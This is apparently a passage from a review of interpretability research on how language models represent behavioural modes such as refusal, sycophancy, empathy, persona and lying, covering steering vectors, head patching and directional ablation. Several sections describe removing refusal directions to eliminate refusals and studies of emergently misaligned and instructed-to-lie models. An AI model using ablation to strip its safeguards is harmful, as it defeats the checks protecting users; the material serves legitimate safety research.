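Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether very different steering vectors are interchangeable, using vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the measured trait by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which they treat as negligible. This is weak evidence that such vectors are interchangeable, because most random vectors have little effect anyway.

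They also compared difference-of-means vectors with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Vectors that point in largely opposite directions should push sentiment in opposite directions if both are strong, so neither may have had much effect at the strength tested. The refusal directions are better evidence that several directions can control one mode, because each clearly changed the behaviour.

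### One decision, several ways to refuse

Refusal directions differ partly in how they make the model refuse. In Joad and colleagues' experiments, the direction for requests that treat the model as human made the model stress that it isn't human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Sparse autoencoder features may explain these differences. A small core of features was active across all kinds of refusal, and many others were specific to a style or subject.

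Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested the style of refusals separately, using prompts that Gemma 2 9B already refused, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. The model usually answers these by describing itself as a language model. Adding the direction for harmful requests raised its use of safety vocabulary, such as "dangerous" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 10.37 matches per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time.

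The reverse experiment added the self-reference direction to harmful requests and raised talk of being a language model from 0.21 to 2.75 matches per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova describe this effect as about ten times weaker than the first, but the absolute increase is only about three times smaller, and it is larger relative to its starting point. The asymmetry is uncertain, since the two word lists also differ and each condition used only ten prompts.

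The direction for refusing harmful requests is also similar to the direction for refusing questions the model doesn't know the answer to. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four matched prompts. For each of the two reasons to refuse, a set had one prompt to be refused and one answerable control. Across six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

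A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared signal commits the model to refusing and later layers specify the reason. The probe results fit this account but don't test whether the signals cause refusals in this way.

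Refusing a request is also distinct from representing it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separable directions for *harmfulness* and *refusal*, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. A model could still represent a request as harmful when its refusal was suppressed.

The single-direction account fits worst in a newer reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing a direction calculated from many categories of request eliminated only 4% of the model's refusals while keeping the text coherent. Removing another direction, averaged over the model's written reasoning, eliminated 88%, but only by making the text incoherent. In the older models that Joad and colleagues tested, removing a direction calculated from a similarly broad range of requests had eliminated most refusals.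 For models of up to about 9 billion parameters, the best current account is therefore a shared core with more specific components, but this account may not extend to reasoning models.

### Three kinds of sycophancy

Steering experiments usually treat sycophancy as one trait. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instead proposed three kinds in advance, based on personality psychology: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving way to avoid conflict. They ran Gemma 2 9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, with a system prompt for each kind and a neutral one. Activations depended overwhelmingly on the situation, so they subtracted the neutral activation for the same situation:

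deviation = activation with the persona prompt − activation with the neutral prompt

From layer 14 onwards, a linear probe identified the kind of sycophancy perfectly. An LLM judge given only the replies chose the correct condition out of five 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It identified 72% of the flattering replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoiding ones.

The perfect score could mean only that the probe had detected which system prompt the model received. Jain and colleagues therefore removed the persona prompts and relied on the situations to create the pressure. Probe accuracy was still 96.7% at layer 18, though this could reflect differences in how the situations were worded. Stronger evidence comes from probes trained in one setting and tested in the other, which reached up to 81.7% accuracy after a correction for a constant difference between the settings,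 compared with about 33% for guessing.

Adding eight directions for each kind of behaviour to neutral runs reproduced 98% of the shift for flattery, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing the directions had less than 7% of the effect of wiping out the whole layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant ways to produce the behaviour. But they removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so the directions remained at the other tokens, and later layers could have restored them.

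Jain and colleagues' abstract describes the attention circuitry as distinct, but their detailed results show that warmth, flattery and conflict avoidance largely share the same heads. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two, and none was specific to flattery or conflict avoidance. Removing all the heads most important for warmth at once had less than 5% of the effect of removing the layer. The study provides good evidence for three distinguishable representations, but much weaker evidence for three separate mechanisms.

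The model's neutral activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding ones 85% of the time, which Jain and colleagues interpret as a sign that it avoids conflict by default. A simpler explanation is that the conflict-avoidance prompt changed the activations least. The study also covers only one model, and it doesn't show that steering can turn one kind of sycophancy into another.

### Empathy directions miss most of what a persona changes

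In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared specific directions with the broader effect of a persona prompt. They divided empathy in support conversations into three parts: acknowledging a person's feelings, interpreting their situation, and exploring it by asking questions. For each part, they computed a difference-of-means vector from 100 responses that showed it and 100 that didn't, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B.

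At layer 15, each vector raised its own score in all three models, but none changed that score alone. In Llama, for example, steering towards exploration raised the exploration score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the acknowledgement score by 0.225. The acknowledgement and exploration vectors were nearly at right angles, so their cosine similarity doesn't predict this side effect. Questions may have taken up space in the reply that the model would otherwise have used to acknowledge feelings.

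Ha and colleagues then gave the models short persona prompts, such as one telling them to be a cynical person. For each persona they took the average shift s in activations from a neutral "person" prompt, and measured how much of it lay in the space spanned by the three empathy vectors:

share = ‖part of s in that space‖² / ‖s‖²

The average share was 2.6% to 3.1%. The formula squares the lengths, so a share of 3% means the part inside the space is about 17% as long as the whole shift. Three random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would capture less than 0.1% on average, so the overlap is small but not negligible.

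Some of the remaining 97% is unrelated to empathy, because a persona prompt also changes vocabulary, opinions and subject matter. Most of the shift would therefore lie outside the three vectors even if they fully controlled empathy. A more relevant comparison is between the acknowledgement score and the activations' cosine similarity to the acknowledgement vector. Persona prompts lowered the score by as much as 0.74 but never changed the cosine similarity by more than 0.055, whereas direct steering in Llama and Mistral changed both together. Persona prompts therefore seem to change empathy mostly by means other than this vector, although the cynical persona did partly follow it.

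The remainder also has structure, like the persona space that Lu and colleagues mapped. The remainder's first five principal components explained 27% to 30% of its variance, far more than random noise would produce in so many dimensions. It isn't known what the remaining components represent, and they could include something as simple as writing style. Ha and colleagues also relied on automatic scores for empathy, so it isn't clear whether people would find the steered replies more empathetic.

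### A truth direction that turns

A direction can also change from layer to layer. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave models true and false statements with instructions to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they calculated a difference-of-means vector between true and false statements at every layer.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest and lying versions of this truth direction were almost parallel in the early layers where true and false statements could already be told apart. From about layer 9 they diverged, becoming perpendicular and then nearly opposite. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction. It also appeared when the model was told to agree with a user's false belief, and when the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's viewpoint. It did not appear clearly when the model was wrong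 because it didn't know the answer.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model first retrieving the fact and then transforming it to suit the instruction. Two fixed directions could produce the same pattern. Suppose one direction separates true from false statements with strength f, and another separates planned answers of "True" and "False" with strength a. Honest runs then have a truth direction of (f, a). In lying runs a true statement leads to the answer "False", so the direction is (f, −a). Their cosine similarity is:

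(f² − a²) / (f² + a²)

With f = 1, this equals 1 at a = 0, 0 at a = 1, and −0.8 at a = 3. The combined direction appears to rotate as the planned answer becomes stronger, even though the representation of the fact hasn't changed.

To look for causes, Yang and colleagues patched the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest runs. Most heads had little effect on their own, but patching a handful in the middle layers together moved the answers most of the way towards lying. The rotation increased as the answers changed, while patching the same number of random heads barely affected either. Because the heads that cause lying also contribute to the rotation, Yang and colleagues conclude that the two have a common cause, not that the rotation causes the lie. The two-direction explanation predicts the same result, because heads that change the planned answer would also change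 a.

Comparing directions at only one layer can be misleading. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal directions for English and Bashkir were almost exactly at right angles at layer 30. But the Bashkir signal was strongest around layers 35 to 40, so some of the apparent difference between the languages may come from their signals peaking at different layers.

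### When is one direction enough?

One direction is a fair summary of a mode if adding it and removing it both change the behaviour across every kind of case the label covers, at the layers where researchers use it. Steering alone is too easy a test because many different vectors can pass it. The refusal direction calculated from all 11 categories nearly meets the full standard in the smaller models, but no direction tested in GPT-OSS-20B does.

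The best evidence that one label covers several mechanisms comes from removing each component separately. When Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features associated with harmful requests, refusals of those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while refusals of questions about the model itself stayed at 100%. Removing the features associated with self-reference lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The samples were small, and evasive answers replaced many of the lost refusals of questions about the model, but separate clusters of activations can't provide this kind of evidence.

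How much the distinction matters depends on the use. In the earlier example with two numbers, the requests at (3, 3) and (3, 0) have projections of about 4.2 and 2.1 onto the difference-of-means direction. The model refuses both, but a monitor with a threshold of 3 would detect only the first.

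## Which layers, heads and tokens carry a mode?

A direction shows how activations differ when a mode is present, but not which parts of the network produce the difference or at which tokens. Activation patching can locate both when a single next word reveals the mode. It is well suited to the planted Latin phrase, because the model's preference for French words over English ones appears immediately after the phrase. In a poem, a flattering review or a page of bad advice, the mode appears over hundreds of tokens, and no single token is enough to identify it.

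### Scoring a whole answer

To find the attention heads that make a model answer in verse by patching, a researcher has to score each run. The first word may not show whether the model is writing a poem or an essay, because both can begin with the same word. For refusal, researchers often search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", but a model can use these phrases and still comply. A researcher could instead generate a full answer after every patch and have a judge read it, but in a model with 40 layers of 40 heads, testing every head on 50 prompts would take 80,000 answers.

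Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, developed a cheaper method. For the verse task, they wrote pairs of prompts that ask the same question, such as "What is truth?", with an instruction to respond either in verse or in prose. The model answers both prompts, which gives one reply of each kind, about 128 tokens long. The researchers then run the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one head with its output from the verse prompt. The model doesn't have to write anything new, because the researchers only calculate how likely the patched model would be to give each of the two stored replies:

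head score = log P(verse reply) − log P(prose reply)

The patched model computes both probabilities given the prose prompt. The log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a head with a slight effect on every token can still score highly. If a patch made each of the 128 tokens in the verse reply 1% more likely, the whole reply would become about 3.6 times as likely (1.01¹²⁸). Sankaranarayanan and colleagues averaged the scores over 50 prompt pairs, ranked the heads from all layers together and steered the highest-ranked ones.

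Patching every head separately still takes many runs, so they also tested attribution patching. This method uses the gradient of the score to estimate every head's effect from two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

The score covers the whole reply, but the opening tokens may determine most of it. Each token's probability depends on the reply so far, so after two lines of verse a model will probably continue in verse whichever head the researchers patch. Breaking the score down by token would show how much of the signal comes from later tokens.

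### Do the selected heads give better control?

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also studied refusal and sycophancy. Their refusal prompts differ in one word, such as asking how to plant a flower or a bomb. In the sycophancy prompts, a user says they love or hate a haiku and asks for a critique. They steered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters, using 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. A reply counted as a success only if an LLM judge gave it top marks for the intended behaviour, relevance and fluency.

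Averaged over these tests, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by either kind of patching, 34% with heads chosen by probes and 27% with random heads. The probes rank a head by how well its activations at the last token predict the kind of reply, which doesn't show whether the head affects the reply. Ranking heads by the effect of setting their outputs to zero did no better than random selection, at 26%. If several heads can do the same job, switching off any one of them changes little, just as removing one refusal direction can leave refusal intact.

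Probes sometimes chose better heads than patching did, depending on how the researchers edited the heads. For verse in SOLAR-10.7B, adding a difference-of-means vector succeeded 46% of the time with heads chosen by patching and 15% with heads chosen by probes. When the researchers instead overwrote each head's output with its average on verse prompts, the rates were 13% for patching and 33% for probes.

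With the best settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time in every task and model except refusal in SOLAR. However, the researchers chose those settings on the same 50 prompts they had used to identify the heads. On prompts from other datasets, success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

Sycophancy was the easiest behaviour to steer on the original prompts, where steering even a random 3% of the heads succeeded every time, but the steering transferred poorly. This may be partly because it changed how the model represented the user's opinion of the haiku rather than the model's tendency to defer to that opinion. The model would then criticise the poem because it represented the user as hating it, which is still sycophancy.

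In some models and tasks, steering all the heads controlled the mode about as well as steering selected ones, though it sometimes made the replies less fluent or relevant. Steering small sets of highly ranked heads tended to lower MMLU scores more than gently steering all heads, perhaps because a small set needs stronger steering. In all these experiments, the researchers applied the vectors to the prompt tokens, so a change made before the reply began could set the style of the whole reply.

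### Three heads for persona and style

In two small models, an even smaller set of heads seems to strongly influence persona. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found three of these "style modulation heads" in layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and three in layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, the same three heads ranked highest for all six traits they studied, including evil, sycophancy, humour and passion.

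To find the right layer, Izawa and colleagues calculated difference-of-means vectors for each trait at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block. In the residual stream, the trait's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block and then stayed nearly constant. They then measured how much each head in that block contributed. If head i supplies the vector dᵢ and the whole block supplies d = d₁ + d₂ + …, the head's score is:

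sᵢ = ⟨dᵢ, d⟩

The scores of all the heads add up to ‖d‖². For example, if one head contributes (3, 3) and another contributes (0, 1), then d = (3, 4) and ‖d‖² = 25. The first head scores 3 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 21, which is 84% of the total, and the second scores 4.

Steering any of the three heads made the traits stronger. Izawa and colleagues also gave Qwen a persona prompt and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. This weakened the traits sharply, while zeroing random heads did not. But the test also zeroed high-scoring heads in layers 15 and 19, so it doesn't show that the model depends on only those three heads.

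Steering the three heads usually preserved coherence better than steering the residual stream. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and Izawa and colleagues compared the average trait score each method reached while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For inducing humour in Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7, while steering the residual stream reached at most 29.6. Across attempts to induce or suppress each trait, steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

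The exceptions in Llama were attempts to make it evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream reached 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads. Izawa and colleagues infer that harmful behaviour involves more than style. The hallucination result is hard to interpret, though, because the judge's definition of coherence included an absence of hallucinations. MMLU would have been a poor substitute for the coherence score, because it changed by no more than 0.5% for the other five traits even when the steered text was incoherent.

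Choosing between steering heads and steering the residual stream is at least partly a choice of which vector to add, though Izawa and colleagues present it as a question of where to steer. A layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream, so steering three heads has exactly the same effect as adding their combined vector to the stream just after that attention block. The vector taken from the full residual stream at that point also contains differences that earlier layers wrote. Steering the heads therefore works better than steering the stream at the same point because it leaves those differences out, which fits Izawa and colleagues' view that the residual stream vector contains a lot of noise.

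The small number of heads may also be specific to these models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found style heads in several layers. In Gemma, the trait directions also turned sharply more than once, so the persona did not seem to form at any single layer.

### Heads shared by misaligned models

Researchers can also trace a mode without a target word by using a direction as the target. Qin, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduced this approach for character traits in *Tracing the Persona Circuit*. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) applied it to three copies of Qwen2.5-3B that they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations.

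For each fine-tuned copy, they calculated a difference-of-means direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, averaging over all tokens in each answer. They then ran the original model, replacing one head's output at every prompt token with the same head's output from the fine-tuned copy. A head scored highly if this swap turned the layer 23 activation at the last prompt token towards the misalignment direction.

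Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 ranked in the top five of 368 for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the expected number of heads in all three top fives would be about 0.001. The rankings are not independent, however, because the copies share the same original weights and the medical copy wrote all the example answers. Some heads may also rank highly after almost any fine-tuning on advice. Ranking the heads of a copy trained on harmless medical advice would help to test this.

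Haseeb and Tahir next let the misaligned copies answer new prompts while replacing the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the top five. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | No heads replaced | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
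|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads did not make the answers less coherent. Random controls are important because disturbing a few heads can change behaviour even if those heads have no special role. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), patching three heads that read a suggested answer in the prompt reversed the suggestion's effect in 17 of the 76 cases where it had changed the model's choice. Patching three random heads from the same group of layers reversed it in 10.

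Haseeb and Tahir used only nine test prompts, with 16 answers to each, so a single unusual prompt could shift the rates considerably. The effect is least certain in the medical copy, where replacing the top five heads reduced misalignment by 10.6 percentage points more than replacing random heads did, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2.

After the five heads were replaced, about 59% of the original misalignment remained in the medical copy and about a quarter in the other two, so other parts of the network must be able to sustain the behaviour. These could be feed-forward blocks or other attention heads, since fine-tuning had changed both. The percentages don't directly measure how much of the mechanism lies outside the five heads. An answer counted as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100, and a small internal change can move many answers across that threshold. A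 replaced head may also have been passing on changes that began in earlier layers.

Haseeb and Tahir tested the three shared heads separately only on fixed answers, measuring how much more likely the misaligned answer was than the aligned one in each copy. Replacing the three heads reduced this difference by roughly 20% to 40% of the average shift that fine-tuning had caused on a separate set of ten prompts. Using the same heads' outputs from another misaligned copy reversed 59% to 119% of that reduction, so the heads are partly interchangeable between copies.

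All three datasets consist of conversational advice, and researchers had already found similar misalignment directions for this format. A copy trained on insecure code would be a harder test of whether misaligned models share these heads.

### Layers where steering works cleanly

The heads that produce a mode are not necessarily in the layers where the mode is easiest to steer. Liu and colleagues looked for the easiest layers to steer using the 20 contrasts described earlier, such as sorting groceries or leaving them in their bags. They steered with vectors they call behavioural mode axes, which are built from activations averaged over all the tokens of each written rationale.

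They added an axis at one layer at a time and recorded how often the model chose the option the axis favours. With A(c) as that rate at steering strength c, the range of control is:

range = A(positive c) − A(negative c)

A broken model can appear to have a large range. Suppose negative steering gives 5 clear choices of the other option and 15 unreadable replies, so A is 0. If positive steering then gives 18 choices of the favoured option out of 20, the range is 0.9, even though most replies under negative steering were unreadable. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only ranges for which fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable. The search used 20 test situations per contrast, so one unreadable reply at a given strength was enough to rule out that strength.

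In Llama-3.1-8B, an early band of layers gave the cleanest control. The average range across five contrasts was between 0.82 and 0.89 in that band and less than 0.30 in the second half of the network. The best layers were about 26% to 28% of the way through the two Llama models and 44% to 49% of the way through the two Gemma models. In Qwen2.5, the best layers were deeper in larger models, going from 41% of the way through the 7-billion-parameter version to 51% in the 32-billion-parameter one.

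An axis taken from situations where the model chooses for itself also worked when the model gave advice or carried out tasks. Across seven models, the favoured option made up 21.3% of choices without steering, 82.7% with positive steering and 9.6% with negative steering. The gap between positive and negative steering was 79.6 percentage points when the model chose for itself and 67.4 when it carried out a task. These modes therefore seem to share a compact band of layers, even though they affect several kinds of work.

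Persona and style seem to be controllable later in the same models. Liu and colleagues got the best control at layer 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in Qwen2.5-7B, whereas the style heads are in layers 14 and 20. The activation caps that Lu and colleagues used in Llama 3.3 70B were later still, in the last third of the network. This may be because an edit has to come early to affect which of two options a model chooses, while tone can still change after the content of the reply is set. The experiments also used different vectors and measures, so a fairer test would compare choice and tone in the same replies.

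### From cue to output

A Latin phrase makes Gaperon-8B switch to French, and Kulumba and colleagues trace this switch through the whole network in three stages. Early attention heads assemble the phrase at its last token, the middle layers carry the signal forward, and the last layer turns it into French words.

In the first stage, the order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the three words. With all nine tokens scrambled, the model preferred French after only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase. When only the words were reordered, the phrase worked at least 96% of the time in every order except a complete reversal, which lowered the rate to 70%.

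Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word and then add the three results, since addition gives the same result in any order. The lower rate for the reversed phrase shows that word position still has some effect.

From about layer 8 to layer 30, the signal is present at the last token, but no feed-forward block strengthens it. Language probes fail to detect it for much of this stretch. Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as at right angles to the model's normal direction for French. That is less certain than the probes' failure, because the researchers could not find a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to detect.

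The feed-forward block in the last layer converts the signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this block's output alone recovered about 62% of the preference. Attention in layer 17 recovered another 22% on average, but the result varied widely between prompts, and disabling that attention did not reliably prevent the switch to French.

At every layer, corrupting the vector at the phrase's last token removed at least about 95% of the preference for French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal has no parallel path through other tokens. The drop is partly expected, because the model computes the next word from that vector. In the earliest layers, the corruption also destroys part of the phrase itself.

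These measurements explain the first French word better than the hundreds that may follow. Once the reply contains some French, that text strongly favours continuing in French, and the original signal may no longer be necessary. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the Latin phrase after the first sentence and checking whether the French continues.

Qin and colleagues describe similar stages for role-play, a much more open-ended mode. The model first collects information about the requested character, then combines it into a stable intention, and finally turns that into words. They found that a model often reverts to its assistant manner when the character signal is present but too weak to override the default. Strengthening the signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved reasoning ability.

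For role-play, then, the token at which a reply begins may not determine everything that follows. But a lot about the reply can still be predictable at that token. Sofroniew and colleagues, for example, could predict a reply's emotional tone at the colon after "Assistant".

### A compact signal with a spread-out route

With the French trigger, the model gathers a signal from several tokens and heads at one token. In other cases, the signal is compact but the model updates it through many connections. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with a puzzle for which they knew exactly how the signal should change next. That signal holds one bit about the puzzle, so it is much simpler than a behavioural mode.

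They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. A state is one of four cells in a grid plus a hidden bit. The cell depends only on which moves the model has seen, while the bit also depends on their order. Two versions of the puzzle, called Q₈ and D₈ after the mathematical groups behind them, have the same grid but different rules for the bit. For example, making a certain move twice flips the bit in Q₈ but not in D₈.

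Shih and colleagues edited the activations at the token where the model had just written the current bit, shifting them towards the average for the opposite value. They left the written token unchanged. The model then computed the next bit from the edited value in 80% of cases in Q₈ and 91% in D₈, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match, so the edit had not just pushed the model towards a particular output. They call the edited signal a register because the model reads the stored value and updates it.

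The register is very compact. The residual stream in this model has 3,584 dimensions, but one direction was enough for the full effect in Q₈ and two were enough in D₈. To find the route by which the model updates the register, Shih and colleagues measured how strongly the next bit followed the edit:

selectivity = P(next bit follows the edited state) − P(next bit follows the original state)

If the next bit follows the edited state in 80% of cases and the original state in 20%, the selectivity is 0.6. The researchers then disabled parts of the network and measured how much the selectivity fell.

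In Q₈, disabling one attention connection in layer 22, from the token with the current bit to the position where the model predicts the next bit, removed 94% of the selectivity. That would reduce a selectivity of 0.6 to about 0.04. In D₈, disabling any single component removed at most 24%. Disabling a route of four attention connections removed 68.7%, leaving almost a third of the effect unexplained.

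A search for one decisive connection would therefore succeed in Q₈ and fail in D₈, although the two puzzles differ only in the rule for a single bit. If behavioural modes work similarly, a researcher who finds one direction for a mode learns little about how many heads they would have to change to stop the model from producing it.

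## When does finding a signal make it possible to control the mode?

Researchers use three main tests to connect a signal with a mode. In the prediction test, they check whether they can predict the model's behaviour from activations recorded before its reply. In the addition test, they add the signal to the activations and see whether the behaviour appears. In the removal test, they remove the signal and see whether the behaviour stops.

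A signal can pass one of these tests and fail another. A direction that represents how vague a request is could predict clarifying questions without causing them. A signal can also be enough to cause a behaviour without being necessary for it, as in the earlier refusal example with two numbers.

### Clarifying questions pass all three tests

Jalal-Kamali's study of clarifying questions in Llama 3.3 70B included all three tests. In the prediction test, the probe scored 0.87 on Llama and 0.72 on the small model. The difference may mean that the kind of reply Llama will give is already determined by the last token of the prompt, or only that a larger model represents the request in more detail. The prediction test therefore doesn't show whether the signal causes the behaviour.

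The table gives the results of the addition test, as the share of replies that asked a clarifying question at each steering strength.

| Strength α | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The replies stayed fluent and on topic even at the extremes. The experiment did not include random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much of the change any large disturbance could cause. But such a disturbance would probably change the rate in the same direction whichever sign the vector had, and here the two signs had opposite effects.

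The removal test did include a random direction. Removing it made almost no difference, while removing the fitted direction cut clarifying questions by more than 50% in both halves of the requests. Removing the fitted direction also had a consistent effect across requests. In the first half, 14 replies changed from a question to another kind of reply and 2 changed the other way. In the second half, all 18 changes were away from questions.

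Subtracting the vector at full strength stopped clarifying questions completely, but ablating it left some. This may be because other signals can also cause these questions. It may also be because ablation sets the projection onto the vector to zero, which may not be a typical value for requests that the model simply answers, whereas subtraction can push the projection past zero.

Jalal-Kamali also used a form of regression to fit a direction to each half. These directions separated new requests about as well as the difference-of-means directions, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91 compared with 0.89 and 0.96. But the two regression directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the two difference-of-means directions. Quite different directions can therefore predict the same behaviour about equally well, so their accuracy doesn't show which one to steer with.

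### A located signal that steering hardly changes

Errors in mathematics allow a clean test of whether locating a signal makes control possible, although they are not a behavioural mode. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. For example, one wrong minus led Qwen2.5-72B to give the determinant of a matrix as 323 instead of 83. The error occurs at a single token, so it is much easier to trace than a persona or a tone.

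Agarwal and colleagues tested five models of 14 to 72 billion parameters on determinants and on integration by parts. At every layer, they translated the activation just before the sign into scores for the next token, and calculated:

lead = score of the sign the model wrote − score of the other sign

In each combination of model and task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the traceable errors. The researchers then subtracted a direction that represents "minus" at a few late layers that contributed strongly to the lead. They fixed their predictions and the standards for passing before scoring a new batch of solutions.

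On the new errors, steering turned between 4% and 93% of wrong minus signs into plus signs, depending on the model and task. The highest rate, in Llama 3.3 70B, is based on only 14 errors. Across all the data, random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 signs. Phi-4 had the lowest rate, about 4% on both tasks, even though its lead peaked late in 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors.

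One reason is that Phi-4 was extremely confident in its wrong signs. On determinants, the wrong sign's median lead over the right one was 17.8, which makes it about 50 million times as likely (e¹⁷·⁸). About 15 layers contribute to that lead. Replacing the outputs of the 15 strongest with their averages lowered it by only 1.34, so either other parts of the network compensate or the measure of each layer's contribution misses much of the lead's source. Adjusting the steering strength separately for each error changed about half of the signs.

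Phi-4's signal counts as the best localised only because Agarwal and colleagues measured localisation by how late a signal peaks. It is also the most evenly spread across the late layers. If they had counted the layers that carry it, they would have called it diffuse, and its resistance to an edit at a few layers would be less surprising.

A failed removal test doesn't rule out control by steering. In Mistral-Small, removing the contributions of five important layers together hardly changed the lead, but subtracting the minus direction changed 69 of 91 wrong signs in integration.

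Successful steering also doesn't show that researchers understand what they are controlling. In Llama, subtracting the direction turned 131 of 138 *correct* minus signs in determinants into wrong plus signs, while none of 72 correct plus signs changed. The direction represents the minus sign, whether or not that sign is correct. Researchers who tested it only on errors might have concluded that it corrects arithmetic.

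Agarwal and colleagues suggest that steering works better when late layers always push towards minus than when they strengthen whichever sign the model has already chosen. Their own results don't fit this well, because the key layer in Llama strengthens either sign, and Llama had the highest success rate.

According to Agarwal and colleagues, Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar result for facts, in that the layers where causal tracing locates a fact don't predict where editing the weights will change it.

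### The best detector can be the wrong direction to remove

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, explain why directional ablation sometimes does too little and sometimes ruins the text. They edited only the last layer of eight models, where it is possible to calculate exactly what the edit does to the next token. With n as the number of dimensions and s as the strength (1 for ordinary ablation), the result is:

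new scores = c × (old scores − s · √n · cos(h, v) · f)

Here f is a fixed list of how much the direction v favours each word in the vocabulary. The number c is positive, so it doesn't affect which word scores highest. The cosine similarity between the activation h and the direction v sets the strength of the edit, so h stays unchanged only if it is at right angles to v.

However, last-layer activations all share a large component, so even activations on ordinary text may be far from perpendicular to v. Suppose that activations average (0, 4) on ordinary prompts and (3, 8) on prompts that cause the behaviour. The difference is (3, 4), which gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Ablating v moves both averages to (−1.92, 1.44). This removes the difference between them, but it also moves both to a point unlike anything the model normally produces.

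Centred ablation first removes from v the part that points along the ordinary average, here (0, 1), which leaves (1, 0) after rescaling. Ablating this direction leaves (0, 4) unchanged and moves (3, 8) to (0, 8). The last step of the network depends only on an activation's direction, not its length, so (0, 8) and (0, 4) lead to the same word.

Dang and Ngo tested this mainly on refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, half of the replies degenerated into repetition under ordinary ablation, compared with 1% under centred ablation. In the four models where v overlapped most with the ordinary average, centring also preserved 12 to 40 more of every 100 replies to harmless requests, but it made little difference to them in the other four models.

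They also compared how well a direction identifies the relevant prompts with how much removing it changes the behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, the direction from linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method for separating two groups, identified these prompts with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the difference of means. But removing the LDA direction changed the behaviour much less than removing the difference of means, both in Gemma 2 9B and in the two other models they compared. Dang and Ngo found that the words the LDA direction favours have little to do with refusal.

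For example, suppose two groups of activations differ on average by 10 in one number, which also varies by about 10 within each group, and by 1 in another number, which varies by only 0.1. The second number is the better detector because the groups barely overlap on it. A classifier will therefore give almost all its weight to the second number, and removing the classifier's direction will leave the difference of 10 in place. If the model's behaviour depends on the first number, the classifier will not have found the signal that controls it.

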